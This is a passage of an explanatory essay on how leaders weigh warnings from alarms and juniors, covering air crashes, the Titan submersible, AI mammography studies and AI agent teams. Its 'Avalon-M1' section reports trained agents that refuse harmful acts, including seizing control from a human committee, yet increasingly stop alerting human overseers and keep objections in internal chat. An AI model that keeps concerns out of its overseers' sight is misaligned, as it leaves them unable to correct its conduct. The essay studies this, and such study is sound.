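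Real colleagues are usually somewhere in between. Let *e* be the probability that the colleague merely repeats the alert. Otherwise he looks for himself, and then speaks up with probability *a* in danger and *b* in safety. His warning has a likelihood ratio of

*L* = (*e* + (1 − *e*)*a*) / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.09, a colleague who always checks for himself has a ratio of ten. Even a small chance that he is only repeating the other warning reduces the gain sharply.

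| Chance that the colleague only repeats the alert | Likelihood ratio of his warning | Chance of danger after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9.2% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 1 | 1.0% |

A 10 percent chance that the colleague is only echoing the machine roughly halves the result, because independent observers seldom speak up when all is well. Most needless warnings after a false alert are therefore echoes. Asking the colleague what he has seen will often reveal whether his warning is independent.

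### Korean Air 8509

On the evening of 22 December 1999, a Korean Air Boeing 747 freighter bound for Milan crashed less than a minute after taking off from London Stansted, killing all four people aboard. The captain was flying. His attitude director indicator, which displays an aircraft's pitch and bank, showed pitch correctly but was frozen at wings level.

The aircraft had an alarm for this fault. According to *S2/2000* (2000), an interim bulletin from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), a comparator checked the captain's display against the first officer's. If they differed by 4 degrees for more than a second, a buzzer sounded and lights came on in front of both pilots. Separate navigation units fed the two displays, and a standby indicator between them had its own gyroscope and power supply.

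The comparator alarm shows that the two displays disagree but not which one is wrong. Pilots can check the standby indicator to find out. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three instruments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the captain's display shows level flight and the other two instruments show a steep bank, either his has failed alone or both of the others have failed together. The single failure is at least 999 times as likely.

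Earlier the same day, another captain had made this comparison when the alarm sounded as he turned after takeoff from Tashkent. He looked at the standby indicator and the first officer's display, realized that his own was wrong, and handed over control. He later fixed the problem by switching his display to the third navigation unit. He knew without being told that the aircraft was banking, but he was flying in daylight under a clear sky, while the crew at Stansted entered cloud at about 400 feet in the dark.

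The Tashkent crew also left a warning, but it may not have reached the pilots who took over at Stansted. Their flight engineer wrote in the log that the captain's display was unreliable in roll, and told the airline's ground engineer that switching to the other unit had fixed it. The ground engineer and two local colleagues reseated a loose socket behind the display and pressed its test button. The display passed, but the test could not detect a fault in the navigation unit that supplied its data. The two flight crews never met. The ground engineer then boarded the accident flight with the log, so nobody knows what he wrote in it or whether he told the pilots about the fault.

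The table draws on the bulletin and two accounts of the investigators' final report, the Flight Safety Foundation's *Erroneous Roll-attitude Indication Cited In Loss of Control of B-747 Freighter* (2004) and Flight Safety Australia's *The bonfire of the inadequacies*.

| Moment | The warning | The pilots' response |
|---|---|---|
| About 17 seconds after takeoff | The buzzer sounds three times | None audible |
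| Passing 1,200 feet | The buzzer sounds twice more | The captain remarks that his distance-measuring instrument is not working |
| About 21 seconds before the end | The buzzer starts again and sounds nine or ten times | The first officer answers a controller's instruction to change frequency |
| Bank of 46.5 degrees | The flight engineer says in Korean that the bank is not working, or "not accepting" | None |
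| Four seconds later | The flight engineer calls "Bank, bank!" | After five seconds the captain says a phrase translated as "Eh you" |
| Soon afterward | The flight engineer mentions the standby indicator | The captain asks for radar guidance |

The flight engineer spoke once more when the bank angle was beyond 80 degrees. The aircraft hit the ground with its nose about 40 degrees down and its wings close to vertical.

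Somebody probably switched off the alarm. Flight Safety Australia quotes the investigators as saying that the last series of tones stopped midway through a tone, which suggested that "the crew" had cancelled it, but they did not say who. Each pilot could silence the buzzer by pressing a flashing light on the instrument panel in front of him. If the captain pressed his, he had noticed the alarm and may have dismissed it. If the first officer did, he had noticed it and still said nothing. Either man could also have pressed the light out of habit, to stop the noise.

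The alarm may have seemed like a nuisance by then. A display frozen at wings level matches a working one whenever the wings are close to level, so turbulence could have set off the first two bursts and level flight could have ended them. This is a guess, but Flight Safety Australia reports that the early chimes came during turbulence.

The flight engineer had evidence beyond the comparator alarm, since he named the axis of the problem and the alarm did not. He was also experienced, with 4,511 hours on the 747. But his first call was closer to a report of a broken instrument than to a warning that the aircraft was rolling over. His words about the standby indicator are harder to interpret. The investigators thought he wanted the captain to look at it. Flight Safety Australia gives the words as "Standby indicator also not working", which would mean that he distrusted the one instrument that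 could have shown which display was right. He did not tell the captain to level the wings in either version.

Investigators noted that pilots learn to believe their instruments, and a captain who turns the control wheel and sees no bank on his display may well turn it further. But the same display correctly showed the nose dropping, and the captain did not correct that either. He therefore seems to have missed good information on the instrument he trusted as well as warnings that contradicted it. The investigators suspected he was fixated on the distance reading he needed for a noise-reducing turn. Fatigue may have contributed, because it was after 3:30 a.m. in Seoul. The investigators ruled out unconsciousness because he kept moving the controls and talking about navigation.

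The first officer had a working display but said nothing about the bank. He was 33 and had 195 hours on the 747, compared with the captain's 8,495. Before takeoff, the captain had taken over some of his radio calls, rebuked him for missing another, and criticized him twice more in the next few minutes. The investigators believed these remarks discouraged him from contributing further.

*Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* (2003), published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, reproduces the investigators' list of causes. They found that the first officer either did not monitor the aircraft's attitude or monitored it and failed to alert the captain. They did not conclude that he was too intimidated to speak. He had told the captain which heading to fly, so he had not stopped talking altogether, and in the final seconds he was also handling the radio. Both facts are compatible with distraction,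 but they also fit a junior officer who will pass on routine information but will not tell an irritated captain that he is losing control.

Malcolm Gladwell's cultural explanation for Korean Air's accidents does little to settle this. John Frearson, an Australian who flew for the airline for 11 years, told Flight Safety Australia that he found it simplistic. He said that in a Qantas landing accident in Bangkok, three months before the Stansted accident, a senior pilot from an Australian culture had also failed to challenge a colleague. The flight engineer at Stansted was Korean too, and he spoke up at least four times in under 20 seconds.

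### Airblue 202

The captain of Airblue 202 had much longer to respond. On 28 July 2010 his Airbus A321 flew into the Margalla Hills near Islamabad, killing all 152 people aboard. He was 61 and had 25,497 flying hours, while his first officer was 34 and had 1,837, 286 of them on this type of aircraft. *A321, vicinity Islamabad Pakistan, 2010*, an accident summary on SKYbrary, reports that for about an hour after takeoff the captain intermittently quizzed and lectured the first officer in a "snobbish tone". Pakistani investigators concluded that this treatment had humiliated the first officer and left him submissive.

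The weather at Islamabad was poor. One of the two aircraft ahead had landed, and the other had diverted. The crew had to approach the runway from one end, turn away, and circle to land from the other end while keeping the airport in sight. The captain had designed a wider circuit and told the first officer to program it. He ignored a controller's recommendation to stay close to the runway, descended below the minimum altitude, and flew north toward the hills.

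| Seconds before impact | The warnings |
|---|---|
| About 70 | The terrain system gives its first caution of terrain ahead; the first officer tries to get the captain to turn left |
| About 55 | Two more cautions in quick succession |
| About 40 | The first in a series of orders to pull up |
| 7 to 0 | The last two orders to pull up |

The system gave a total of six cautions and 15 instructions to pull up. Between alerts, a controller asked whether the crew could see the airfield or just the ground, and they replied that they could see the ground. The first officer's last words began, "Sir we are going down", according to the official report as quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

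The 21 alerts were much weaker evidence than 21 independent warnings would have been. The terrain-ahead cautions and most of the pull-up warnings came from the predictive part of the system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. An error in the position or the map could have produced all of them. The last two pull-up warnings were reactive, which means they were triggered by the ground actually rising toward the aircraft. They confirmed the earlier alerts with new evidence, but only seconds were left by then.

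The first officer's plea to turn left may not have been fully independent of the terrain alerts either. The investigators noted that he seemed well aware of how important the alerts were. But his plea also included a direction, which the "terrain ahead" alert did not, and left was the way back toward the airport.

The captain may have accepted part of the advice and tried to turn. According to SKYbrary, he mishandled the heading selector, so the aircraft turned right instead of left, and he apparently did not understand what he was doing wrong. That does not excuse his failure to climb, because the crew could have followed an order to pull up without diagnosing the problem, and they had about 40 seconds after the first one.

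The official investigation called the first officer a "passive bystander". This is harsh, because he asked the captain to turn and finally said that they were going down. But he did not take the controls, and neither remark made clear that he would if the captain failed to act.

How much the first officer's hour of humiliation contributed to the crash is less certain than the official account suggests. Experts from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, later reviewed the investigation. *Airblue crash* (Farooq, 2012), citing unnamed sources, reported that they had called the published report incomplete and said the investigating board was not independent because it was part of Pakistan's aviation authority. The experts reportedly believed that the captain was spatially disoriented, meaning he could not correctly interpret the aircraft's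 movement or altitude, and said the authority had denied them crucial information about the crew. Both explanations could be true, but if the captain was disoriented, he is less likely to have understood the warnings and chosen to defy them.

### Titan

The alarms on the two aircraft sounded within a minute or so of the crash, but the operator of the submersible *Titan* had about 11 months' warning. OceanGate, a private American company, designed, built and ran *Titan* to take people to the wreck of the *Titanic*. The occupants sat inside a carbon-fiber cylinder with titanium ends. *Titan* imploded on a dive on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including the company's head, Stockton Rush, who was operating it, according to PBS.

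The hull had acoustic sensors to detect the sounds of material breaking and strain gauges to measure how the hull deformed under pressure. GeekWire reported that OceanGate had hoped this monitoring system would give advance warning of trouble.

The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) traces the loss to dive 80, in July 2022. After the submersible surfaced, its hull probably suffered one or more delaminations, in which layers of the composite separate. The hull suffered more damage, of unknown origin, after dive 82. The investigators concluded that OceanGate should have retired the vessel immediately after dive 80, but did not know the hull was damaged because it had analyzed the monitoring data badly. OceanGate kept using the submersible until it imploded on dive 88.

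Ladkin (2025), a specialist in system safety, points out in the note *NTSB Report on the Titan Loss* that the damage at the end of dive 80 came with very loud noises, which people could notice too. But a person who hears a bang and an acoustic sensor that records it are picking up the same sound, so they count as little more than one warning. The strain gauges' evidence was more independent, because a hull can make a harmless noise without changing how it bends under load. The investigators compared strain readings from dive 75 with those from dives 80 to 83.

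The NTSB found that OceanGate's sensors recorded evidence of the hull damage, so in that sense the monitor worked, but the company misinterpreted the data. Unlike in the cockpit accidents, nobody in the NTSB's account silenced an alarm or talked over a colleague. The investigators also found that OceanGate had not tested the hull enough to establish its strength. Without such tests, a company has little basis for judging how a failing hull's readings would differ from a sound one's, so it cannot reliably estimate the likelihood ratio of any warning.

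OceanGate had reason to act even if it was unsure that the hull was failing. The NTSB cites a customs declaration that valued *Titan* and its launch system at about $4.2 million. Suppose that the loss of five lives is equivalent to $50 million. Scrapping both would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a fatal failure was more than 4.2 / (4.2 + 50), or about 8 percent. Pausing to inspect the hull would have been worthwhile at a much lower probability, and no emergency prevented an inspection while the submersible was out of the water.

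The US Coast Guard investigated separately and also judged the deaths preventable. Sea Technology's *USCG Report* names inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection as the main factors, and The Maritime Executive's *USCG Finds Glaring Failures on Sub Titan* (2025) describes the Coast Guard as highly critical of the company's management. These causes go well beyond a neglected warning, and a soundly designed hull would have depended less on anyone's ability to read the sensors.

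### How one belief can defeat two warnings

Someone who already has a harmless explanation for an alarm may assume that a colleague's warning adds no new evidence, even when it does. The First Air captain, who blamed the magnetic pole for his instrument readings, would have expected the same readings to worry the first officer, so he would have considered the warnings about equally likely whether his explanation was right or wrong. At Stansted, the standby indicator in the middle of the instrument panel showed the evidence that could have corrected a mistaken belief.

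Silence from a third person can also cancel a warning. Suppose a captain assumes that his first officer would speak up about a dangerous bank nine times out of ten and would never raise a false alarm. By the formula for silence, hearing nothing from him cuts the odds of danger to a tenth of what they were, which exactly offsets a flight engineer's warning with a likelihood ratio of ten. But if the captain's earlier rebukes have made the first officer only 10 percent likely to speak up about a dangerous bank, his silence should cut the odds only to nine-tenths. A captain who does not realize that his rebukes had this effect will find the silence more reassuring than he should.

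The alarm may encourage that silence. A first officer who hears a buzzer or a "pull up" warning knows that the captain can hear it too, and may feel that there is nothing left to report. He can then avoid the social risk of challenging the captain without seeming to withhold anything. This could explain the first officer's behavior at Stansted, and perhaps why the one at Islamabad did not do more, but neither man survived to confirm it, and a cockpit recording cannot show their reasons. If alarms do have this effect, adding one could prevent a human warning that the captain would otherwise have heard.

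Control over the monitor also matters. The pilots at Stansted could stop the buzzer by pressing a light, without first resolving the disagreement that had set it off. The amber lights would have stayed on, but dimmer. OceanGate had far more control. It interpreted the data on whether diving was safe, although it depended on continued dives. Its head took the submersible down himself, which suggests that he believed in the hull. The greater danger in such an arrangement is therefore that the person in charge will interpret a warning to fit what he already believes, rather than hide it.

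### The limits of three chosen cases

None of these accidents clearly involved a leader who weighed two warnings and rejected both. The Korean Air captain may never have registered the warnings, the Airblue captain may have tried to turn and failed, and OceanGate misread its own data. These are different failures, so a remedy for one might not help with the others.

Like the cockpit transcripts, the three cases exclude occasions when warnings worked, so we cannot tell from them how often warnings from a crew member and a machine both fail. For example, the Tashkent captain's response is public only because the next crew to fly his aircraft died.

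Researchers could make the missing comparison in a simulator by giving captains the same fault with an alarm alone, a first officer's warning alone, or both. In some runs, the first officer would name the instrument he had checked. If captains treat the two warnings as separate evidence, they should respond most often when the first officer reports his own reading. When he only repeats the alarm, they should respond hardly more often than they do to the alarm alone. In other runs, researchers could let real first officers speak freely, to test whether they say less once an alarm has sounded.

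## AI systems that warn, and the people who overrule them

The alarm on the Korean Air freighter could signal only that two displays disagreed. Many newer monitors use learned models, software that derives rules from many examples, and can give more detailed warnings. A model that reads X-rays can mark the spot it rates as suspicious. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can give reasons, answer objections and make its wording milder or stronger.

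A learned model's errors are harder to predict than a simple alarm's. A nurse knows that a heart-rate alarm goes off above a set limit, so she can often guess when it will be needless. Nobody can state an equivalent rule for a model that reads mammograms (breast X-rays). In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists examined 304 false marks from such a model. Most surrounded something visible, such as harmless calcium deposits, but in 23 cases the radiologists saw only normal tissue.

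An explanation from the model may not solve this problem, because it adds evidence only if the model gives better reasons when the danger is real than when it is not. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that current models tend to be overconfident even when wrong, and that explanations may not be a reliable basis for trust.

### The German safety net

Germany's screening program invites women aged 50 to 69 for mammograms, which two radiologists read separately. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the scan with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of what happened when radiologists at 12 sites could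 use AI software when reading the scans. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023.

The software tagged more than half of all scans as normal before anyone read them. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5 percent for a "safety net". The radiologist first judged each of these scans without any help. An alert marking the suspicious area appeared only if the radiologist called the scan normal, and the radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert.

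| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that at least one radiologist read with the software | 260,739 | |
| Scans that the software rated highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% of scans |
| Alerts shown to a radiologist who had called the scan normal | 2,233 | 0.9% of scans |
| Alerts dismissed | 1,156 | 52% of alerts shown |
| Alerts accepted | 1,077 | 48% of alerts shown |
| Women recalled after an accepted alert | 541 | 24% of alerts shown |
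| Cancers found | 204 | 9% of alerts shown |

Radiologists therefore kept their original reading after about half the alerts. About half of the alerts that did change a radiologist's mind led to no recall, presumably because the consensus conference saw no need for one. At least 9 percent of the alerts correctly flagged cancer in scans that a radiologist had just called normal. That is a high rate, given that about 0.6 percent of all the women screened had cancer.

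Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. This may be a slight overstatement, because each scan had a second reader who might have caught some of them. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which in some women would never cause harm. An alert about such cells can be valid but not worth acting on, like many of the bedside alarms nurses hear.

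The radiologists took time to consider the alerts, spending a median of 99 seconds on scans with a safety-net alert, compared with 30 seconds on scans the software had not classified and 16 seconds on those it had tagged as normal. They also overruled the software on 8,032 scans it had tagged as normal, sending them to the consensus conference. Doctors found 20 cancers among these scans.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while recalls hardly changed. But scans were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the scans it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program had a better zoom function and made it easier to share notes with colleagues. The usual program could not show safety-net alerts, and 3,140 scans in the comparison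 group would have qualified for one. The researchers adjusted for this habit and found almost no remaining bias when they checked, but some of them work for Vara, which makes the software.

The switching also shows that a person can avoid a monitor's warnings without rejecting any of them. These radiologists had practical reasons to use the other program and probably did not think they were turning off an alarm.

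### What happened to the dismissed alerts

PRAIM could not show whether the radiologists were right to dismiss 1,156 alerts. Few of the women concerned had further tests, so any cancers would be found only later, and Eisemann and colleagues planned to look for them after two to three years. The dismissed alerts would include about 7 cancers if their cancer rate matched that of the whole program, and about 219 if it matched that of the accepted alerts.

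Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centers. They had 39 months of follow-up data, so they did not have to wait to learn who had developed cancer. An AI system from Google replaced the second human reader. Pairs of specialists made the final decision in cases that required arbitration. One center required it for every proposed recall, and the other only when the readers disagreed.

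The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Doctors had found 13 of these cancers at the original screening. Another 28 caused symptoms before the next screening, and 52 were found at that screening, about three years after the first.

Before arbitration, the AI and the first human reader together flagged 32 percent of the cancers that appeared between screenings, while two human readers flagged 15 percent. Specialists' arbitration reduced these figures to 9 and 6 percent, removing most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early.

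The published percentages imply that the specialists' arbitration also cut needless recalls from about 5,300 to 1,400 but missed about 117 cancers, including some that only the human reader had flagged. That is about 33 needless recalls avoided for each cancer missed. Rejecting all these warnings was better than accepting them all if missing a chance of early detection is less than 33 times as bad as a needless recall. After arbitration, the program would still have recalled about four healthy women for each cancer found, so by the program's usual standards the specialists were not careless.

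Many of the correct alerts marked the wrong place. Researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked somewhere else. A specialist who saw healthy tissue at the marked spot and rejected the alert made a sensible but mistaken decision. In 24 cases, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. These are the best candidates for warnings that the specialists should have believed, although some of the cancers may have been too faint to justify a recall at the time.

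*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of an AI system on current patients in Aberdeen, Scotland. Specialists reviewed 1,345 scans that the AI had flagged but routine double reading had cleared. They recalled 55 women, or 4 percent, and found 11 cancers. The yield was much lower than in Germany, probably because this system flagged far more scans and the whole routine process, including any arbitration, had already cleared every scan the specialists reviewed.

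Before the AI prompted another review, four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration, which normally means that at least one reader had wanted a recall and colleagues had decided against it.

The Aberdeen specialists recorded why they dismissed the other 1,290 alerts. In 54 percent of cases, comparison with older images showed no notable change, and in 30 percent the marked area looked benign. These are better reasons than the stock phrases doctors often choose when they dismiss a drug alert. But 63 percent of the reviews took 30 seconds or less, and the three-year follow-up was not yet available, so nobody can say how many of the reasons were sound.

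The AI also recommended recall for more women than expected, 14.6 percent compared with 13.0 percent in an earlier study at the same site. De Vries and colleagues suspect that chance or a software change in the X-ray machines caused the increase. During PRAIM, the company updated its AI models three times. What users have learned about how often a system is wrong may therefore be out of date.

A randomized trial offers some reassurance about AI-supported screening overall. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that among about 106,000 women, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 occurred between screenings with AI support, compared with 1.76 with standard reading. These rates are not broken down by whether alerts were accepted or dismissed.

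### Whether doctors treat a machine like a colleague

A doctor may reject an AI's opinion because it is unconvincing, or because it comes from a machine. Sossavi and colleagues tried to separate these reasons. Four radiologists reviewed scans from 220 women after a first reader had marked them. The researchers randomized whether the first reader was an AI or one of five other radiologists, and whether the reviewer knew which.

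Reviewers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong opinion when it came from the AI. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot, so this does not prove that reviewers distrusted machines. Reviewers removed 63 percent of the AI's marks around large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21 percent of those around benign lumps.

The effect of disclosing the first reader's identity is better evidence about attitudes. Reviewers corrected errors in 19.1 percent of cases when they knew the identity and 13.6 percent when they did not. The paper's summary attributes the difference to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but its detailed results describe disclosure in general.

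The added scrutiny may explain why the reviewers dismissed 13 correct cancer marks, apparently all from the AI. There were only four reviewers, so one unusually skeptical person could account for much of this. Cancer was also far more common in these scans than in real screening, which would have made the reviewers more alert.

### A robot in the meeting

A machine could also give juniors more chance to speak without offering an opinion itself. Komura, Ozaki and Yamada (2024), in *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy*, tested this with ten groups, each with one experienced doctor and two students or junior doctors. Each group held three ten-minute discussions about AI in medicine, with a 28-centimeter robot on the table.

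In one discussion, the robot turned toward the juniors when they spoke and once a minute asked the quieter one, "What do you think?" It ignored the senior doctor. In another, it treated all three participants alike, and in a third, it did not move. The order of the discussions was random.

The senior doctors' speaking time differed across the three conditions (p = .026) and tended to be lowest when the robot ignored them, but no difference between any two conditions was statistically significant. Neither the juniors' speaking time nor the number of times anyone spoke clearly changed. The title claims more than these results support, which the researchers partly acknowledge by calling for more refined experiments.

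Even a clear result would have left the main problem open. The robot never disagreed with the senior doctor, the discussions involved no danger, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone took the juniors' views into account. A first officer may talk more and still not say that the captain is making a mistake. Encouragingly, the senior doctors were about equally satisfied in all three conditions, so a prompt of this kind may not cause the resentment that a blunt challenge can.

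An AI that challenges a team has no obvious rank. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an AI that took part in the group chats and documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. Among other things, it could point out that a project was drifting from the team's earlier decisions. The researchers interviewed 17 users and found no settled view of what the AI was or where it stood in the organization. Users felt it should earn its autonomy gradually.

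A captain can judge a first officer's warning partly by the officer's training and record, but these teams were still working out what would count as a record for an AI. The interviews cannot show how often teams accepted the AI's objections or whether those objections were right.

### AI agents as subordinates

AI agents are systems, usually built on language models, that carry out tasks with some independence. One agent can pass work to others, which creates a chain of command without people in it. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the authority gradient to these chains. They suggest that a more capable agent may give a weaker one a task beyond its abilities or leave out necessary details, and that the weaker one may not object. Language models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever gives the instructions.

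Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. Suppose agent A passes an instruction to B, which passes part of it to C. If each agent checks only for plainly forbidden requests, a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain. The researchers want agents to stop and question requests that are permitted but ambiguous in context, which they call "dynamic cognitive friction". This questioning would produce false alarms, and a person who had to answer too many needless questions might start approving requests without reading them carefully.

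The same paper recommends "steeper authority gradients" for tasks with irreversible effects, such as deleting a database. Taken literally, this would discourage objections where they matter most. The advice makes sense if the agent loses freedom to act but can still object, as a first officer can when the captain has the final say. The paper presents a conceptual framework and does not test these ideas.

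*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) reports an experiment on rank among agents. Teams of five agents wrote business reports about 43 gaming laptops, using product details and customer reviews. Each laptop got two reports. In the hierarchical team, a manager agent could order the others to revise their work up to twice. In the flat team, it could only comment. Everything else was the same, including which language model filled each role.

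Reports from the hierarchical teams contained 53 percent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", than those from the flat teams. Their first drafts had about as much hedging as the flat teams' reports. The difference appeared only after the manager ordered a revision, when writers typically kept most of the draft but softened its claims. The closest human parallel is someone who becomes cautious after a rebuke, rather than a first officer whose mitigated speech is deferential from the start.

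The effect was also small in absolute terms. Hedges rose from 3.30 to 5.03 per 1,000 words, or about two extra words in a report of this length. Counting hedges also cannot distinguish evasion from honest doubt. Each team had a critic agent that checked claims against the source material, so some revisions may have correctly softened unsupported claims.

Five AI judges rated the flat teams' reports as slightly clearer and more useful. Two people compared 20 pairs and, excluding ties, preferred the flat version 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance. More importantly, no agent in this experiment had to warn a superior about a danger, so the result shows that orders can change how firmly an agent writes, but not whether an agent would hide a risk.

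### Agents that refuse but do not report

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing warnings. The researchers trained a language model to work as a small company, with a chief executive agent and up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. The agents shared a reward for completing tasks. At ten points during training, the researchers put them into three invented situations, with 30 runs of each, and counted how often they alerted a human outside the group.

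| Situation | Harmful act | Reports at training step 50 | Reports later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can take control from a human committee | No agent did | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Managers want engineers to approve a doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused | 68% of engineers | 36% at the lowest point, 53% at step 200 |
| Other agents press them to join a cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, 0% from step 186 |

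The agents kept refusing to do harm, but in two of the three situations they almost stopped telling anyone about it. Zarov and colleagues call this the "insularity problem". They based the situations on an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents coordinated with each other and none alerted a human.

The agents wrote out their reasoning before acting, so this experiment offers evidence of unspoken concerns, which a cockpit recording does not. In the cyberattack situation, an agent considered alerting the evaluation team in at least 97 percent of runs up to step 180, though at that step hardly any agent did so. If the written reasoning is a fair record, this was safety silence rather than a failure to notice. At step 200, the share of runs with such reasoning fell to 70 percent, so some groups may not have considered a report at that point.

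Some of the agents posted firm objections in the group's shared chat, where outside overseers might not see them. They were like a crew that refuses an improper order but doesn't report it to the airline.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. This is plausible, since messaging an outsider takes time and does nothing to complete the task, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers also did not train a single agent the same way for comparison, so the decline may have nothing to do with working in a group. A simple lack of reward does not easily explain why reporting in the safety-report situation recovered to 68 percent at step 190 before slipping again. The model was also much smaller than the leading ones and received far less training.

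### A flagged ChatGPT account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight months earlier, an automated system at OpenAI had flagged her use of ChatGPT, as the company's vice president of global policy confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

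Accounts of the internal debate come from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays the Journal's report that the user had described scenes of gun violence and that about a dozen employees discussed whether to call the police. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, also citing the Journal, adds that some of them urged the company to do so and that its leaders decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral, but O'Leary's letter does not describe a disagreement between staff and leaders.

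If the reporting is right, an automated system and several employees raised warnings, and the people in charge partly overrode them. The warnings were not fully independent, since the employees were reading the same conversations that had triggered the system. But the employees judged the content for themselves, so their concern added evidence beyond the alert.

OpenAI had reasons to be cautious about referring users to the police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the company thinks needless referrals invade users' privacy and can cause distress when police arrive unannounced. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and most people who write about violence never commit any. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 accounts like this one belonged to a future attacker, and that a referral had an even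 chance of preventing the attack. Referring them all would be worthwhile only if an attack was more than 20,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is. If 1 in 100 belonged to a future attacker, an attack would only have to be 200 times as bad, and the case for calling the police would be overwhelming.

Whatever the true number was, the rule had a weakness because it required signs of imminent planning, and someone who intends violence may never type a target or a date into a chatbot. O'Leary acknowledged this problem when describing OpenAI's newer, more flexible criteria, and said the company would refer the same account under them.

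The police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI's reviewers had the conversations but not this history, so neither they nor the police could weigh the two together. A referral might have brought the evidence together, although nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack. Information was similarly divided at Marshall, where emergency services took calls about the smell while the control room looked at the pressure readings.

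Banning the account was a compromise that also kept OpenAI from seeing what the user did next. She used a second account, which the company discovered only after the police had released her name. By September 2026, the company faced several lawsuits over its role, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

One known attack by a user whom OpenAI did not refer to the police cannot show how good its referral decisions were overall. That would require following up the other dismissed cases, as the German researchers planned to do with their mammograms. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the previous year and decide whether the police should see it. Such a review could find cases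 that deserved a referral, but measuring how often the original decisions were wrong would also require finding out what those users went on to do.

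## Training juniors to challenge and leaders to listen

The AI agents that stopped alerting humans may have done so because their training did not reward reporting. Airlines and hospitals have people rehearse set steps and phrases for giving warnings, so that a worried junior does not have to invent an objection on the spot. Some also try to change how leaders receive warnings, but researchers have tested this much less.

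### Two remarks, then action

*Order in the Cockpit* (Pope, 1988) describes the "two-communication rule", an early United Airlines procedure that most crews had adopted by then. Under this rule, crew members should suspect that a colleague is impaired, even if he looks normal, when he fails to respond appropriately to two remarks. One unanswered remark is enough if the aircraft has strayed far from standard procedure or its planned flight path. Most flight managers added that the pilot monitoring takes command if safety is about to be compromised.

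This rule applies when the captain responds inappropriately or not at all, but not when the first officer merely disagrees with him. A captain who says he is turning to avoid a storm has responded, whether or not the first officer agrees. Pope gives a harder case. A captain wanders 20 degrees off course and climbs 700 feet without explanation. The first officer asks, "Are you all right, sir?" and the captain sneers, "Of course!" The captain is clearly conscious, but he still has not explained what he is doing.

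Pope worried that a first officer who applied the rule to a healthy captain might end up wrestling him for the controls. The same could happen with a captain who recovered partway through and remembered neither remark. Some managers therefore softened the last step, requiring the pilot monitoring only to "be prepared" to take command. That makes a struggle less likely, but a first officer can then wait too long to take over.

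The procedure spread to medicine as the two-challenge rule. KevinMD (2013), a physicians' blog, reports that crisis-management courses in anesthesiology teach it heavily. *Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient*, which describes a simulated emergency for anesthesia residents, sets out the version in TeamSTEPPS, an American teamwork program for health care. A team member states the concern, the problem and a solution. If nobody responds, the team member repeats this and makes sure the other person acknowledges it. If that fails, the team member uses stronger language or calls a supervisor. A first officer near the ground has nobody higher to call, but a nurse can seldom take over an operation, so the last step in medicine is usually to appeal to someone more senior.

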